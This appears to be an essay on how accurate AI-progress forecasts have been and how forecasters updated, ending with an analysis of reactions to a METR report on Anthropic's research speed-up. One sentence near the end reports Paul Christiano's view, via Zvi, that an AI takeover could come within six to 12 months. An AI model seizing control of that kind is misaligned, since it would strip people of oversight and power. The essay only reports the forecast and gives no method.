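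Todd's 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the average forecast of every group on the panel, so most panelists were further off. He had also forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030. Going from 32% to 97% multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem by about 70, and he expected that to take roughly four years. The actual odds rose 24-fold in the nine months to September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. First, he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, but on the logistic curve that the ECI uses, it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to about 18%. Second, in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress followed the new one.

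Forecasting halfway between the two trends was reasonable if both were equally likely, because it limits the miss to half the gap whichever trend holds. But the midpoint is then an unlikely outcome, so the interval has to include both trends. Todd's intervals on the two benchmarks he missed were too narrow, and that was a bigger mistake than where he put the median.

It isn't clear how much we can learn from the misses about forecasters in general. Two of Todd's five scored forecasts fell outside his intervals. With perfect calibration, two or more misses in five would happen 8% of the time for 90% intervals, 26% for 80% intervals and 81% for 50% intervals. These figures assume the misses are independent, which is doubtful when the same few models set the records in both mathematics and coding.

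The choice of questions also biases the evidence toward benchmarks on which progress is fast. People write benchmarks for skills that current models lack and the next models might acquire, and they drop benchmarks that stop being interesting. FrontierMath, for example, tests a skill that AI companies were working hard on. Benchmarks with slow progress, such as Steinhardt's robustness test, get less attention, and forecasts for them might have turned out too optimistic.

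Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. But this is little evidence that they forecast well, because people who expected very fast progress in AI mostly said the same. AI revenue was a better test, and most forecasts of it were too low.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences answered a survey. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not formally validated the proof, which could take years. If the proof holds up, the survey's median was off by about 28 years. This one event doesn't make Todd a poor forecaster, since events given a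 7% chance should sometimes happen, but a median of 2054 among so many experts is harder to excuse. Todd thinks he overestimated the gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

A forecast from August 2025 that turns out too low shows that the forecaster's starting estimate was wrong, but it would take a series of dated forecasts on the same question to show that she failed to update. Todd says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, so he seems to have updated within a few months.

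### When dates move later while scores rise

During 2025, benchmark scores rose quickly while some forecasts of advanced AI moved to later dates. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for general AI went from about 2031 to about 2033. In August, Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029. He also lowered his probability for the start of 2033, from 50% to 45%.

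This isn't necessarily a mistake, because forecasters update on the difference between what happened and what they expected. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt wrote that he had thought a time horizon of eight hours by August was plausible, but the best model was at a little over two. He therefore moved his short-term dates later, even though progress had been faster than usual. He considered that the same data might also strengthen the case for full automation by 2033 by making a fast trend more believable, but decided that the lack of any very large jump mattered more.

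Forecast dates also move later simply because time passes. Suppose someone thinks AI has a constant 10% chance each year of reaching some milestone. Her median date is then always 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without the milestone. She can predict this drift and still be coherent, because coherence doesn't require the expected change in a median to be zero. It does require this of her average date. Each year there is a 90% chance that the average moves one year later and a 10% chance that the milestone is reached and the average moves about nine years earlier, so the expected change is zero.

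Drift of this kind could explain about one of the two years by which the Metaculus forecast moved. It explains less of Greenblatt's change. If the yearly chance were constant, his 25% probability for the start of 2029 would have fallen to about 22% by August 2025 with no news, but he cut it to 15%. So about two thirds of his cut came from how he read the evidence, and in hindsight he read too much into it, because time horizons were growing faster again within months.

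### Were the November updates late?

METR's report on Anthropic led many people to shorten their timelines in November 2026. Lifland's new median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was about three years earlier than his previous one. Zvi agreed with the direction but thought that most of the change came from people correcting an earlier failure to update, and he asked what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. AI companies had been saying for months that their models were speeding up the companies' research. Six weeks before the report, in the document released with Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

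His question restates the martingale rule in plain words. The forecaster was 70% sure that Anthropic had sped up sharply and thought there was a 75% chance that METR would confirm it. If METR confirms it, she can reasonably move to 80%, but not to 95%. For her expected forecast to stay at 70%, she would then have to drop below zero after a report that didn't confirm it. If she jumps to 95%, either she never really expected METR to confirm it or she hadn't been using the evidence she already had.

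The numbers in the report were not very new. Anthropic had already raised its estimate for its benchmark index from at least 1.5 times the old pace to 1.7 times before METR put it at 1.9. If the gain above 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding uplift, the step from 1.7 to 1.9 accounts for about two months of Lifland's 36-month move, and something else must account for the other 34.

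Some of it came from information that wasn't public, such as the scores unreleased models got and METR's failure to find a major bottleneck. Zvi made only minor updates on these points.

The rest depends on how much a reader had trusted the companies. A report that repeats a known claim can be strong evidence if it comes from a more reliable source. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the speed-up is real. Anthropic would announce a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 45% of the time if it weren't, because a company has reasons to talk up its products. Its announcement raises her estimate to 46%. METR would confirm a real speed-up 80% of the time and a false one only 10% of the time, so its report raises her estimate to 87%. Someone could therefore have read every company statement and still have had good reason to change their forecast substantially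 in November.

The calculation goes wrong if METR and Anthropic share a source of error. METR relied heavily on Anthropic's benchmark index and on interviews with its staff. Suppose that, if Anthropic's claim of a speed-up is false, there is a two-thirds chance that a misleading index caused it, and that METR would then make the same mistake 80% of the time. METR's report then raises the forecaster's probability of a speed-up only from 46% to 55%. Whether 55% or the earlier figure is closer to the truth depends on how much independent checking METR did, which is hard to judge because of the redactions. The report is more credible because METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, so they were less likely to see one just because they were looking for it.

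Zvi also worried that some people were now going too far, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. The same person can update too late and then too much, for example by staying at 10% in August when the evidence supported 40%, then jumping to 80% when it supports 55%. Zvi and Lifland's group roughly agree on the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, differs from them more, and by Zvi's account sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. METR's range for the speed-up is too wide to support much confidence in any particular year.

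Updating late worsens a forecaster's accuracy score even if she eventually reaches the right forecast. The tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied scored people every day a question was open. Suppose a year-long question resolves as yes, and the evidence justified moving from 20% to 80% after three months, but she waited until six months. Her average Brier score would be 0.30 worse than if she had moved on time, about twice the gap between the best and worst groups in the study.

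The movement test can't detect late updating. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a signal, or checks the news only occasionally, passes the test because her forecasts match those of a coherent person who saw less. To detect it, an analyst needs to know when each piece of evidence became public and what the forecaster said just afterwards. The AI Futures Project published forecasts in August and again in November, so outsiders can't tell from them whether its members changed their views in the weeks after Anthropic's first estimate or only when METR reported.

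The criticism therefore fits some people better than others. Forecasters who already believed the companies' figures had little reason to move their dates by years in November. Those who had doubted the figures had a better reason, if they had doubted them because they came from the companies and had looked at the evidence.
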